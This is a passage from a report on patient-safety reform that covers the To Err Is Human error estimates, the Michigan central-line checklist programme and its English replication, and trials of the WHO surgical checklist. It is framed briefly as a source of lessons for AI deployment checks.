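# Surgical checklists and patient-safety reform as models for AI deployment procedures

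## What did To Err Is Human say, and did hospitals become safer?

AI companies have to decide which checks to require before each release and whether the system is safe enough for the public. Some people working on that decision look to hospitals, where skilled staff do complicated, risky work under time pressure. Reformers there have spent about 25 years trying checklists, incident reports and changes in working culture, and hospitals keep a record on every patient, so researchers can study whether these reforms worked.

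### The 1999 report

Many people in the field date modern patient safety from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human*, released in November 1999 and published as a book in 2000. The Institute was a private non-profit that advised on US health policy under a congressional charter. *To Err is Human* argued that most medical errors come from faulty systems of work rather than careless individuals.

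One of the committee's examples was the hospital ward that stocks certain drugs at full strength, although they are toxic unless diluted. If a tired nurse picks up the wrong vial, punishing her does not stop another nurse from doing the same, so it is safer to move the vial. In the summary for policymakers, the Institute of Medicine wrote that medical error "is not a 'bad apple' problem." The committee still held people responsible for their own conduct.

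To Err Is Human bases its argument on the difference between errors and adverse events. An error is a failure to complete a planned action as intended, or the choice of a wrong plan. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Many errors injure nobody, and adverse events often happen without any error. Pneumonia after an operation, for example, is an adverse event, but it was preventable only if the staff made an error, such as cleaning their instruments badly.

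To Err Is Human set a minimum goal of halving errors within five years. Anaesthesia offered some grounds for optimism, because deaths had fallen from about two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. The report attributed this decline to better monitoring, practice guidelines and other systematic changes.

### Where the 98,000 deaths came from

Newspapers picked up the report's estimate that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. The committee extrapolated it from two studies in which reviewers searched patients' records for injuries. The Harvard Medical Practice Study covered more than 30,000 patients discharged from 51 New York hospitals in 1984. The second covered 15,000 discharges in Colorado and Utah in 1992. The Institute of Medicine printed enough of the inputs to redo the arithmetic. Each row below multiplies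 the result of the row above.

| Step | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7%, or 1,243,000 | 2.9%, or 974,000 |
| Share of those events that ended in death | 13.6%, or 169,000 | 6.6%, or 64,000 |
| Share of adverse events judged preventable | 58%, or 98,000 | 53%, or 34,000 |

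The New York column matches the committee's upper estimate, but the other column is about 10,000 below the lower one. In *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), Sox and Woloshin reviewed the studies the committee cited and described the methods behind the lower figure as unknown. Most of the gap between the columns comes from the third row, since New York's adverse events were twice as likely to end in death. The last row also assumes that the preventable share of all adverse events, most of them minor, applies to the fatal ones.

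The main dispute is also about that last row. Sox and Woloshin could confirm the adverse-event rates but not the number of deaths. They found that the original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and that nobody had formally tested whether two reviewers reading the same chart would agree that better care would have prevented the injury. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical error*, a digest from the federal agency for healthcare quality, reviewers in later studies have reached only moderate agreement even on whether an adverse event occurred or contributed to a death.

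A second difficulty is that many people who die in hospital were close to death when they arrived. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes a study that year in which two researchers, Hayward and Hofer, asked 14 internists to review the deaths of 111 patients at seven veterans' hospitals and estimate how long each would have lived with the best care. The internists' answers implied that 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive, but only 0.5% would have lived another three months in good condition.

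Lucian Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study and sat on the Institute's committee, attacked the result in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (Leape, 2001). He pointed out that 6% of 111 is about seven patients, all from a convenience sample of elderly veterans. He also thought the three-month test was irrelevant, because the purpose of investigating an error is to protect future patients, whatever the prognosis of the patient it harmed. He is right about the purpose of an investigation, but a headline figure for lives lost depends on how long people would otherwise have lived, and the 98,000 figure makes no allowance for that.

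The estimate may also be too low, because the two studies counted only recorded injuries above a set level of harm. Leape maintained that virtually everyone who had seriously investigated medical accidents found higher numbers. Later work has not settled the question. A 2020 review led by Benjamin Rodwin found a lower figure for preventable deaths, but Medical Xpress (2020) reported that he had to extrapolate it from hospitals in Canada and Europe. The 98,000 figure is a rough guess from 1984 records and could be too high or too low, but the systems argument does not depend on it.

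### What the committee asked for, and what it got

The committee made four main requests:

- Congress should create a national centre for patient safety, with $30 million to $35 million a year at first, to set goals and report on progress.
- Hospitals should have to report adverse events that caused death or serious harm, in a standard form, to their state governments.
- Staff should be able to report lesser errors and near misses voluntarily and in confidence, with legal protection so that lawyers could not use the reports in court.
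- Regulators, accreditors and large purchasers of care should hold hospitals to explicit safety standards.

The committee wanted to keep mandatory reporting separate from voluntary reporting because the first is meant to hold hospitals to account and the second to help staff learn. Whether to separate the two is also a question in AI incident reporting.

In *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, Leape and Berwick called progress "frustratingly slow", although both had been members of the committee and were sympathetic to its work. The standards had advanced furthest. In 2003 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, began to require 11 safe practices, including checks on patient identity and on the site of an operation. The national centre existed in a reduced form, inside the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Congress had voted $50 million a year for safety research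 from 2001, but in 2004 it tied nearly all of the money to information technology. The country still had no agreed national safety goals, and Leape and Berwick called for some. Congress passed the legal protection for voluntary reports in July 2005, two months after their review.

Mandatory reporting remains a patchwork of state and federal rules, and it captures few cases of harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report from the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of 299 known cases of harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* says the equivalent figure in the inspector general's 2012 report was 86%. It adds that hospitals usually missed events because staff did not think of them as harm or because no rule required staff to disclose them. HHS OIG's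 *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals also passed on few of the events they had caught.

Leape and Berwick blamed the slow pace mainly on medical culture. Doctors valued their autonomy and feared lawsuits, and few hospital boards had made safety a real priority. The payment system also discouraged reform, because hospitals could bill for treating injuries they had caused.

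### Whether harm fell

Nobody could say in 2005 whether errors had halved. Leape and Berwick found no comprehensive national monitoring. AHRQ's one attempt at a national estimate, based largely on insurance claims, showed little improvement.

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine, Salmasian and colleagues, 2023), the best-known recent count, examined a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. It found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, at least one preventable event in 6.8%, and a preventable event that was serious or worse in 1.0%.

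The first number is about six times New York's 3.7%, but these data cannot show that hospitals became more dangerous, because the two studies measured harm differently. Bates and colleagues used a trigger method, in which nurses searched each record for clues that earlier research had linked to harm and physicians then judged the flagged cases. The team also counted mild injuries, whereas the Harvard reviewers had counted an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. A more thorough search with a lower threshold finds more harm in the same hospital. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review, found that even among studies that use triggers, the share of admissions with an adverse event ranges from 7% to 69%.

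The same two studies can just as easily support the opposite conclusion. New York's figures imply that 2.1% of admissions involved a preventable adverse event above the Harvard threshold, while 1.0% of admissions in Massachusetts involved a serious preventable one. That looks like the halving the committee wanted, but this comparison is no more trustworthy than the opposite one, because the two studies used different severity scales.

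Measuring a trend requires using the same method in different years. The HHS inspector general did this in *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, which repeated an earlier national review of Medicare patients (Medicare is public insurance mainly for people over 65). The share of patients who suffered some harm in hospital was 27% in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. Patients also got sicker over the decade, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm* (2022), so care may have improved somewhat even though the rate of harm barely changed.

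AHRQ's monitoring is more encouraging. Its reviewers check records each year for a fixed list of adverse events. AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)* reports that these events fell by 31% to 39% between 2010 and 2019 among patients admitted for major surgery, heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. For patients with any other condition, the unadjusted rate stayed flat from 2012 to 2019, at 70 events per 1,000 discharges.

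These results are probably consistent. Hospitals seem to have reduced several of the harms the government was counting, while overall harm changed much less. The official lists can be very narrow. Only 5% of the harm events the inspector general found were on the list Medicare uses to cut payments to hospitals with poor records.

In the newest national figures, from AHRQ's *Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice* (2025), the share of Medicare hospital stays with an adverse event fell from 7.1% in 2021 to 5.2% in 2023. These figures can't be combined with the earlier series because AHRQ switched to a new monitoring system in 2020. Part of the fall is probably recovery from the pandemic, when hospital infections rose sharply, as the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2024) recounts from federal data. Infections kept falling in 2024, though. Bloodstream infections from central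 lines (tubes placed in a large vein) dropped another 9% that year, according to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Current HAI Progress Report*.

Death certificates show a different trend from the records reviewed by AHRQ. Deaths that doctors attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US* (2022). But the rise could have come from doctors becoming more willing to write down adverse events as a cause of death, so the records reviewed by AHRQ deserve more weight.

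### How to tell whether a programme worked

National trends cannot show which reform, if any, deserves the credit. To find that out, researchers have to study particular programmes, and most have used the simplest design, a before-and-after study. This compares outcomes before a change with outcomes after it, with no comparison group that went without the change. Leape and Berwick printed a table of such results, including falls of 92% and 95% in central-line infections. Hospital staff had sent them several of the results in the table by letter. The Michigan infection programme and the World Health Organization's surgical checklist also became well known through before-and-after results.

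The weakness of the design is that it can't separate a programme's effect from the background trend, meaning improvement that would have happened anyway. In AHRQ's national figures, adverse events fell from 83.1 per 1,000 discharges in 2021 to 59.4 in 2023. An average hospital that adopted a useless checklist at the end of 2021 could therefore have announced a 29% drop in harm two years later. Hospitals also tend to start programmes after an unusually bad year, which is usually followed by a better one.

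A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers use chance to decide which hospitals, wards or patients get the programme and which carry on as usual. The background trend and the rebound from a bad year then affect both groups alike, so any difference between the groups is due to the programme or luck. These trials are hard to run in hospitals. A surgical team cannot easily use a checklist on one patient and forget it for the next, so researchers often have to randomise whole wards or hospitals, and they rarely have many to work with.

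A 95% confidence interval is a range around a result that allows for chance. If researchers drew many samples in the same way and calculated a range from each, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. The inspector general's 25% came from 770 patients, which by a simple calculation gives an interval of roughly 22% to 28%. The 27% from ten years earlier falls inside that interval, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. It could also be real, because an interval that includes "no change" does not show that nothing changed.

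Preventable deaths are rare, so a sample big enough to measure injuries quite well can still give a very wide interval for deaths. Bates and colleagues found one preventable death among their 2,809 admissions. Scaled up to the 33.6 million admissions that the Institute of Medicine used, that is about 12,000 deaths a year, with an interval from roughly 300 to 67,000.

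## What reduced central-line infections in Michigan, and did it work elsewhere?

The best-known success in patient safety began in a 16-bed surgical intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor there, wanted to stop central lines from infecting patients' blood. About half of all intensive care patients in the US had a central line at the time. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) estimated that as many as 28,000 of these patients died of line infections each year. That is the top of a wide range, based on 35% of infected patients dying of the infection. At the average published estimate of 18%, the figure would be about 14,000.

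### The first checklist

Berenholtz and colleagues describe five changes, which the hospital made over almost three years. In February 1999 it adopted a policy on central lines and began teaching staff the infection guidelines. That June the unit put all the equipment for inserting a line on one cart, because doctors had been collecting it from eight places. From June 2001 the team asked every day whether each patient's lines could come out. In November 2001 the team introduced the checklist, which a nurse at the bedside filled in while the doctor inserted the line.

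For the first two weeks, nurses observed the doctors without their knowledge. The doctors followed every guideline in 62% of 26 procedures. In December the unit's leaders told the doctors about the checklist and gave the nurses stop authority, the recognised right to halt a procedure if someone missed a step, except in an emergency. If a doctor ignored the warning, the nurse was to page the senior physician. Nurses stepped in at 12 of the first 38 procedures. They told the researchers that the checklist made this easier because everyone now expected it.

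The unit's infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to zero at the end of 2002. (One catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day.) The starting figure dates from almost four years before anyone used the checklist, though an account carried by CBS News credits the checklist with taking the rate to zero. A cardiac surgery unit in the same hospital, which got only the teaching, went from 5.7 to 1.6 over the same period, a fall of 72%. Teaching or a background trend could explain much of the improvement in Pronovost's unit too. That unit averaged about 1,000 catheter-days a quarter, so a rate of 11.3 means only about 11 infections.

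### The Keystone ICU project

In October 2003 Pronovost's group and the Michigan Health and Hospital Association took the approach to a whole state. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, list the five steps they wanted doctors to follow:

- Wash their hands.
- Use full-barrier precautions, such as a sterile gown, gloves and drapes.
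- Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
- Avoid the femoral site, in the groin, where possible.
- Remove lines the patient no longer needs.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five steps, and the researchers picked them because they had good evidence behind them and were easy to adopt. Keystone tested whether hospitals could get staff to follow the existing guidelines.

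The project involved much more than the checklist. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders. The leaders joined a conference call every other week and a statewide meeting twice a year. Units set up carts for central-line supplies, and staff stopped non-emergency insertions when a doctor skipped a step. Each unit received its number of infections every month and its infection rate every quarter. The researchers wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. When the project started, 19% of the hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 64% had it on their carts.

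The units also ran a safety programme meant to change their working culture. Staff learned how accidents happen, chose one failure in care each month to learn from, and worked with a senior hospital executive. At the same time, the units introduced a daily goals sheet and measures to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

Pronovost and colleagues could not separate the effects of these components. They also lacked the money to observe insertions, so they had no measure of how fully staff carried out the checklist, as opposed to recording it as complete.

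### How far infections fell

The 2006 before-and-after study covered 103 intensive care units, which held 85% of Michigan's intensive care beds. The researchers say they could not randomise because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed 90 of the units for another 18 months and recalculated the earlier results with more complete data.

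| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | Before | 16–18 months, 2006 paper | 16–18 months, 2010 paper | 34–36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median unit | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all units | 7.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Rate relative to the start, from the statistical model | 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The median of zero is less dramatic than it looks, because a typical unit had only about 400 catheter-days in a quarter. It means at least half of the units recorded no infections in a given quarter. At a steady underlying rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, a unit that size would average 0.56 infections a quarter and, by chance, would record none in 57% of quarters.

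The mean rate fell by 82%, from 7.7 to 1.4, but the reduction reported in the 2006 paper is 66%. That figure comes from the model in the bottom row of the table (1 − 0.34 = 0.66). The raw mean gives every unit equal weight, however few lines it used. A unit with one infection in 20 catheter-days has a rate of 50 per 1,000, and a few such units can raise the mean. This seems to have happened at the start of Keystone. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the units' rates, was 28.9, almost four times the mean, and according to the 2010 paper, the very high rates were mainly due to small numbers of catheter-days.

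A rough check supports this. The 55 units with starting data had 41,506 catheter-days in total. A rate of 7.7 per 1,000 would mean about 320 infections, or nearly six per unit, but three-quarters of the units had three or fewer. The model uses the number of infections and catheter-days, so an extreme rate in a tiny unit counts for less. It also adjusts for hospital size and teaching status. The 66% is the better estimate of how much infection Michigan's patients avoided.

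Only 55 units had baseline data, because 40 had started the programme immediately and eight reported none. The missing data probably didn't exaggerate the results, since the fall in the infection rate at 16 to 18 months was even larger, at 85%, when the analysis included only the 53 units with continuous data.

Misreporting is harder to rule out. Infection-control staff from outside the units collected the figures, which reduces the risk. But the hospitals had a stake in the results, and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a large insurer, began tying some payments to infection rates, according to the 2010 paper.

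The project also set off a dispute over research ethics. PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2011), a short note on the follow-up, describes it as a controversy over how quality improvement relates to research. Staff were giving patients care that guidelines already recommended, and the Johns Hopkins review board had treated the study as exempt and waived consent. But the team was also testing a programme and publishing the results, and a 2007 decision by the US health department cast doubt on whether the project could continue.

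### Whether the programme caused the fall

Pronovost and colleagues argued in 2006 that the Michigan program had caused the drop in infections. Units had started at different times, so a seasonal dip could not explain the result. Rates kept falling the longer a unit took part, and they knew of no similar drop outside Michigan. The last point now looks weaker, because *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 20 years of data in which central-line infections had been falling steeply since 1990.

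Two controlled studies also favour the programme. One compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region and found that deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, though there was no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. The other was a randomised trial in hospitals outside Keystone, where those using the programme improved faster than the background trend. This trial is the best evidence that the programme can reduce infections.

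The federal government then paid for a national version. PSNet's *Checklists* (2019) says the national programme repeated Keystone's success in a wide range of hospitals, and links to an announcement of a 40% reduction in bloodstream infections. Rates were already falling, so it is hard to know how much of that reduction the programme caused.

### Matching Michigan

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran England's attempt, Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. More than 200 intensive care units joined in four groups, one after another. The units still waiting gave some idea of what was happening without the programme, so the design could separate the programme's effect from changes that were happening anyway.

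Matching Michigan succeeded by Keystone's standards. The mean infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 in the first group to 1.48 across all groups at the end, about the level Michigan had reached. But Dixon-Woods and colleagues report that infections were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined. Each new group started at roughly the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients picked up outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate, also fell at the same pace.

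A before-and-after study would have credited the programme with the whole 60%. The programme may still have helped, because the waiting units were poor controls. They knew it was coming, its materials were on a public website, and some units may have started early. English hospitals also had less room to improve, because their starting rate was half Michigan's and the Department of Health had been promoting nearly the same steps since 2007.

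The infection counts were unreliable. Doctors detect bloodstream infections with blood cultures, so a unit that takes fewer cultures finds fewer infections. The 17 English units that let outsiders check their records took from about 5 to 40 cultures per 100 patient-days. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that uneven detection and reporting led England to set up a standard national surveillance system.

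### Nurses, doctors and peer pressure

If the steps were much the same in both places, the difference may lie in how the two programmes got people to follow them. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) tried to work this out afterwards in *Explaining Michigan*. Three social scientists questioned two of Keystone's leaders, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, and all five co-wrote the paper. They call the "simple checklist" a myth and propose six social mechanisms instead.

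Several of these are forms of peer pressure. Forty units signed up at first, and the rest followed as staying out began to look bad. Regular calls and residential workshops of up to 500 people turned the units into a community whose members cared what the others thought of them. Each unit could compare its infection rate with anonymous figures for the others.

The leaders also had to persuade doctors that infections were preventable. At the workshops they told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They then showed how much infection rates varied between units, which made it hard to argue that units with high rates could not do better.

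The paper's most useful point is about nurses' authority to stop a procedure. A nurse who corrects a doctor during a procedure normally breaks an unwritten hospital rule, and some Michigan nurses said they did not want their "heads bitten off". The checklist made watching the doctor part of the nurse's job, and the strong evidence for each step made it safer to object.

The leaders backed the nurses up by inviting any nurse who could not stop a doctor to phone them. No nurse ever called, but nurses reported that threatening to call worked very well. Some doctors rang to complain that the programme was fomenting revolution. If a unit failed to send in its data, the leaders went to the hospital's chief executive, and they asked units that still sent nothing to leave the project.

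This account is plausible, but it comes largely from the people who ran the programme, and nobody was on the wards at the time to check it. In England, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units for the 2013 study, 17 of which were in Matching Michigan. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their practice. Staff in five others said it had boosted work they were already doing, and in the remaining 11 it had made little difference.

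Only two of the 17 units consistently used the checklist during insertions, as its designers intended. In nine, staff did not recognise that it was meant to be used this way. Yet hygiene was mostly very good in all 19 units, including the two that had not joined. English staff had evidently learned the steps in other ways, so they could follow them well while largely ignoring the checklist.

Hierarchy still got in the way in some places. One junior doctor described inserting lines with gloves as the only protective clothing, because one consultant (a senior doctor) did it that way and would not allow anything else. The transformed unit had dealt with this problem. A determined young consultant there used the unit's unexpectedly bad figures to push for change. He chose senior nurses as observers, encouraged them to interrupt, and had them watch the consultants as well as the juniors. In some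 low-impact units, doctors shown high infection rates decided that the data must be wrong.

Matching Michigan built little of the community that Keystone had. Each group of units met only for two training events, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined them. Many staff saw the programme as one more order from a government they already found punitive on infections. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that the methods worked where staff really used them, but that the programme often failed to get staff to use them. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it relies on staff's own accounts of what had influenced them and on one unit that was transformed. The researchers also concede that Keystone may not have worked in the way they had proposed.

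### What the checklist can do alone

Pronovost objects to being called the "checklist doctor", according to The Hospitalist. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...Peter J. Pronovost, MD, PhD* (2010), he called the checklist "an incomplete story" and said infection rates would not fall unless hospitals also measured them and empowered nurses to speak up. He does think checklists are very good at reducing a clinical guideline, which can run to 300 pages, to a few definite actions to take at one moment. PSNet's *Checklists* adds that they work much better for preventing lapses in routine tasks, where people agree on the right steps, than for problems such as diagnosis.

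Central lines were also an unusually good target because hospitals already had a national definition of the infection and staff trained to count it. Pronovost and colleagues noted in 2006 that most other safety problems had nothing similar.

After Keystone became famous, a congressman decided to ask every state whether its hospitals were using "The Pronovost Checklist", and Pronovost persuaded him to ask about infection rates as well. By Pronovost's account, all 50 states said they were using the checklist, but only 11 measured their infections, and none had rates nearly as low as Michigan's. He opposed making the checklist compulsory, partly because the evidence had already changed and a sixth item, a chlorhexidine sponge, probably belonged on it. He wanted the government to require hospitals to monitor their infection rates but let them work out how to lower those rates.

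## Does the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduce deaths?

Pronovost's checklist dealt with one procedure and one kind of infection. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for almost any operation in any country. Atul Gawande, a Boston surgeon and writer, led its development.

### What the checklist asks for

The checklist has 19 items, divided among three pause points, fixed moments when work stops until the team has gone through that part of the list. The table sorts the main items, as described in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009), into those that check a fact and those that make the team talk.

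| Pause point | Checks a fact | Makes the team talk |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia (at least the nurse and anaesthetist) | Patient has confirmed identity, site, procedure and consent; site is marked; oxygen monitor works; team knows of any allergy; airway risk assessed and equipment ready; fluids ready if heavy bleeding is likely | None |
| Before the first incision (whole team) | Right patient, site and procedure; antibiotics given within the past hour, if needed; scans on display | Everyone gives their name and role; surgeon describes critical steps, duration and expected blood loss; anaesthetist raises concerns about the patient; nurses report on sterility and equipment |
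| Before the patient leaves the room | Name of the procedure recorded; sponges, needles and instruments counted; specimen labelled | Equipment problems to fix; main concerns for the patient's recovery |

Pilots use checklists for the controls and hold separate briefings for the crew. The surgical checklist combines the two, partly because people in an operating room may not know each other's names.

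Gawande argues in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) that many medical failures now happen because clinicians don't apply existing knowledge, which is too extensive for anyone to apply reliably from memory. An intensive care patient needs about 178 tasks a day, so staff who got 99% of them right would still make almost two mistakes daily. Gawande took the idea of a checklist from aviation. In 1935 a new Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because the pilot forgot to release a lock on the controls. Test pilots then wrote a short list of steps that every pilot already knew, and the plane flew 1.8 million miles without an accident.

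Gawande's design rules follow from this. A list should have about five to nine items, all of them steps that are dangerous to skip and that people sometimes do skip. Everyone should know exactly when to stop and use it, and its designers should test it in real work and revise it. He distinguishes two ways of using a list. People can read each step and then do it, as with a recipe, or they can work from memory and then stop to confirm that they missed nothing. The surgical checklist mostly works the second way, and dividing it among three pauses keeps each part to seven items or fewer.

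### The eight-city study

Haynes, Gawande and their colleagues tested the checklist in 2007 and 2008 in eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. Their before-and-after study followed patients aged 16 or over having non-cardiac surgery, 3,733 before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. Between the two periods, as well as introducing the checklist, the researchers told each hospital's lead investigator where its care was falling short.

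Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, complications also fell significantly, but the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% was not significant. The rates for each hospital imply a total of roughly 18 deaths in these four hospitals before the checklist was introduced and 11 after.

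Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before adopting the checklist and for only 56.7% afterwards. The results for individual hospitals make it hard to tell how the checklist worked. One hospital in a high-income country completed all six steps for 94% of its patients in both periods, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Another hospital, in a poorer country, completed all six for none of its patients in either period, and its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

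Antibiotics probably explain the improvement at the poorer hospital. The share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At the richer hospital, the conversations may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them. The improvement could also have been unrelated to the checklist.

The researchers thought a background trend was unlikely to explain the results, because the study took less than a year and a large group of US hospitals had seen no similar change in 2007. They found it harder to rule out that staff worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. However, the results persisted when the researchers adjusted for whether an observer was in the room.

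### Ontario's 101 hospitals

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) launched a national programme within weeks of publication, and from July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this policy to repeat the before-and-after study on a far larger scale. They compared 109,341 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after.

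After Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death, which is the odds of dying after adoption divided by the odds before, was 0.91. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.03, according to the abstract reprinted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* That interval includes 1, which would mean no change, so the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

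Urbach and colleagues add that none of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths. We can learn very little from this, because an average hospital did about 1,100 operations in each period and would have expected about eight deaths, so even a halving would not have been significant.

### How many patients a study needs

Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don’t*, called the Ontario study underpowered, meaning that it had too few patients to detect a real effect. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

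n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate without the checklist and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a checklist with no effect would produce a "significant" difference in only one study in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

For the eight-city result, p₁ is 0.015 and p₂ is 0.008. The term in square brackets is 0.0227 and the squared difference is 0.000049, so n is 7.84 × 0.0227 ÷ 0.000049, or about 3,600. The table gives the same calculation for other reductions in deaths.

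| Fall in deaths | Patients needed per group | Patients the study had per group |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cities, 1.5% to 0.8% | 3,600 | 3,733 and 3,955 |
| High-income hospitals only, 0.9% to 0.6% | 13,000 | 1,898 and 1,980 |
| Ontario, if deaths had halved, 0.71% to 0.355% | 6,600 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Ontario, as observed, 0.71% to 0.65% | 294,000 | 109,341 and 106,370 |

The numbers rise steeply because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so a difference half as large needs about four times as many patients. The formula also treats every patient as independent, but patients in the same hospital share surgeons and routines, so a study usually needs more patients than the formula gives.

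Gawande is therefore right that the Ontario study had too few patients to confirm a fall in deaths as small as the one it recorded. But it had about 16 times the patients needed to detect a halving of deaths, and it would probably have detected any fall of 14% or more. Whatever Ontario's hospitals did in those three months did not have an effect close to the one reported from the eight cities.

### Whether the teams used it

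Critics of the study mostly replied that Ontario's teams had not really used the checklist. Among 97 large community hospitals there in the first half of 2013, nearly all reported 99% or 100% compliance, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. But a designated person, often a nurse in the room, records only whether the team completed the list, so these figures give little information about fidelity, which is how fully a team carries out the checklist.

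In an editorial quoted by The Incidental Economist, Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked. He thought the checklist probably failed in Ontario because teams did not use it. He also noted that 90% of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist used a standard version unchanged, and he took this as a sign that staff had never met to adapt it.

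Better evidence of this gap comes from Britain, where researchers watched operations. After the NHS made the checklist compulsory, almost every hospital reported adopting it. By Gawande's account, the observers found that teams followed the critical elements in just 9% of cases, and many surgical teams resisted the checklist. Surgeons don't reliably follow some other safety procedures either. When removing a gallbladder, they are supposed to expose certain structures before they cut, to avoid injuring the bile duct. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of surgical video in which surgeons had done this correctly in only 9% to 16% of operations.

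Poor use of the checklist could explain Ontario's result. If the checklist halves deaths when teams really use it, and they really used it in a fifth of operations, deaths would fall by 10% overall, close to the 8.5% fall in Ontario. A less effective checklist used in every operation could produce the same fall. Nobody observed the operations, so the study does not show which explanation is correct.

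Gawande also objected that Ontario had no team training and did not track adoption, and that three months was too short a time. He pointed to a programme in US veterans' hospitals that gave teams a day of training. Deaths there took three months to start falling and then fell every quarter for a year, and the 74 hospitals in the programme had an 18% reduction in deaths compared with controls.

Urbach and colleagues replied that they had used the same methods as the studies that found large benefits, and that few critics had considered whether the checklist might not work. Their complaint is fair, because if every disappointing result is blamed on bad implementation, no result can count against the checklist. A health ministry also needs to know what happens when it orders hospitals to use a checklist, and patchy use is part of what happened in Ontario.

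In one Dutch hospital, patients whose teams had completed the checklist had less than half the odds of dying. Supporters often cite such differences, which partly reflect how much danger the patients were in to begin with. Teams are most likely to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are also most likely to die.

### Studies with a comparison group

In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 BMJ debate, Urbach and Justin Dimick argued the sceptical side against Haynes and Gawande. They discussed one randomised trial, which Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. In two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010, five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in an order the researchers drew by lot. In this stepped-wedge design, as in Matching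 Michigan, the groups still waiting for the checklist served as the comparison.

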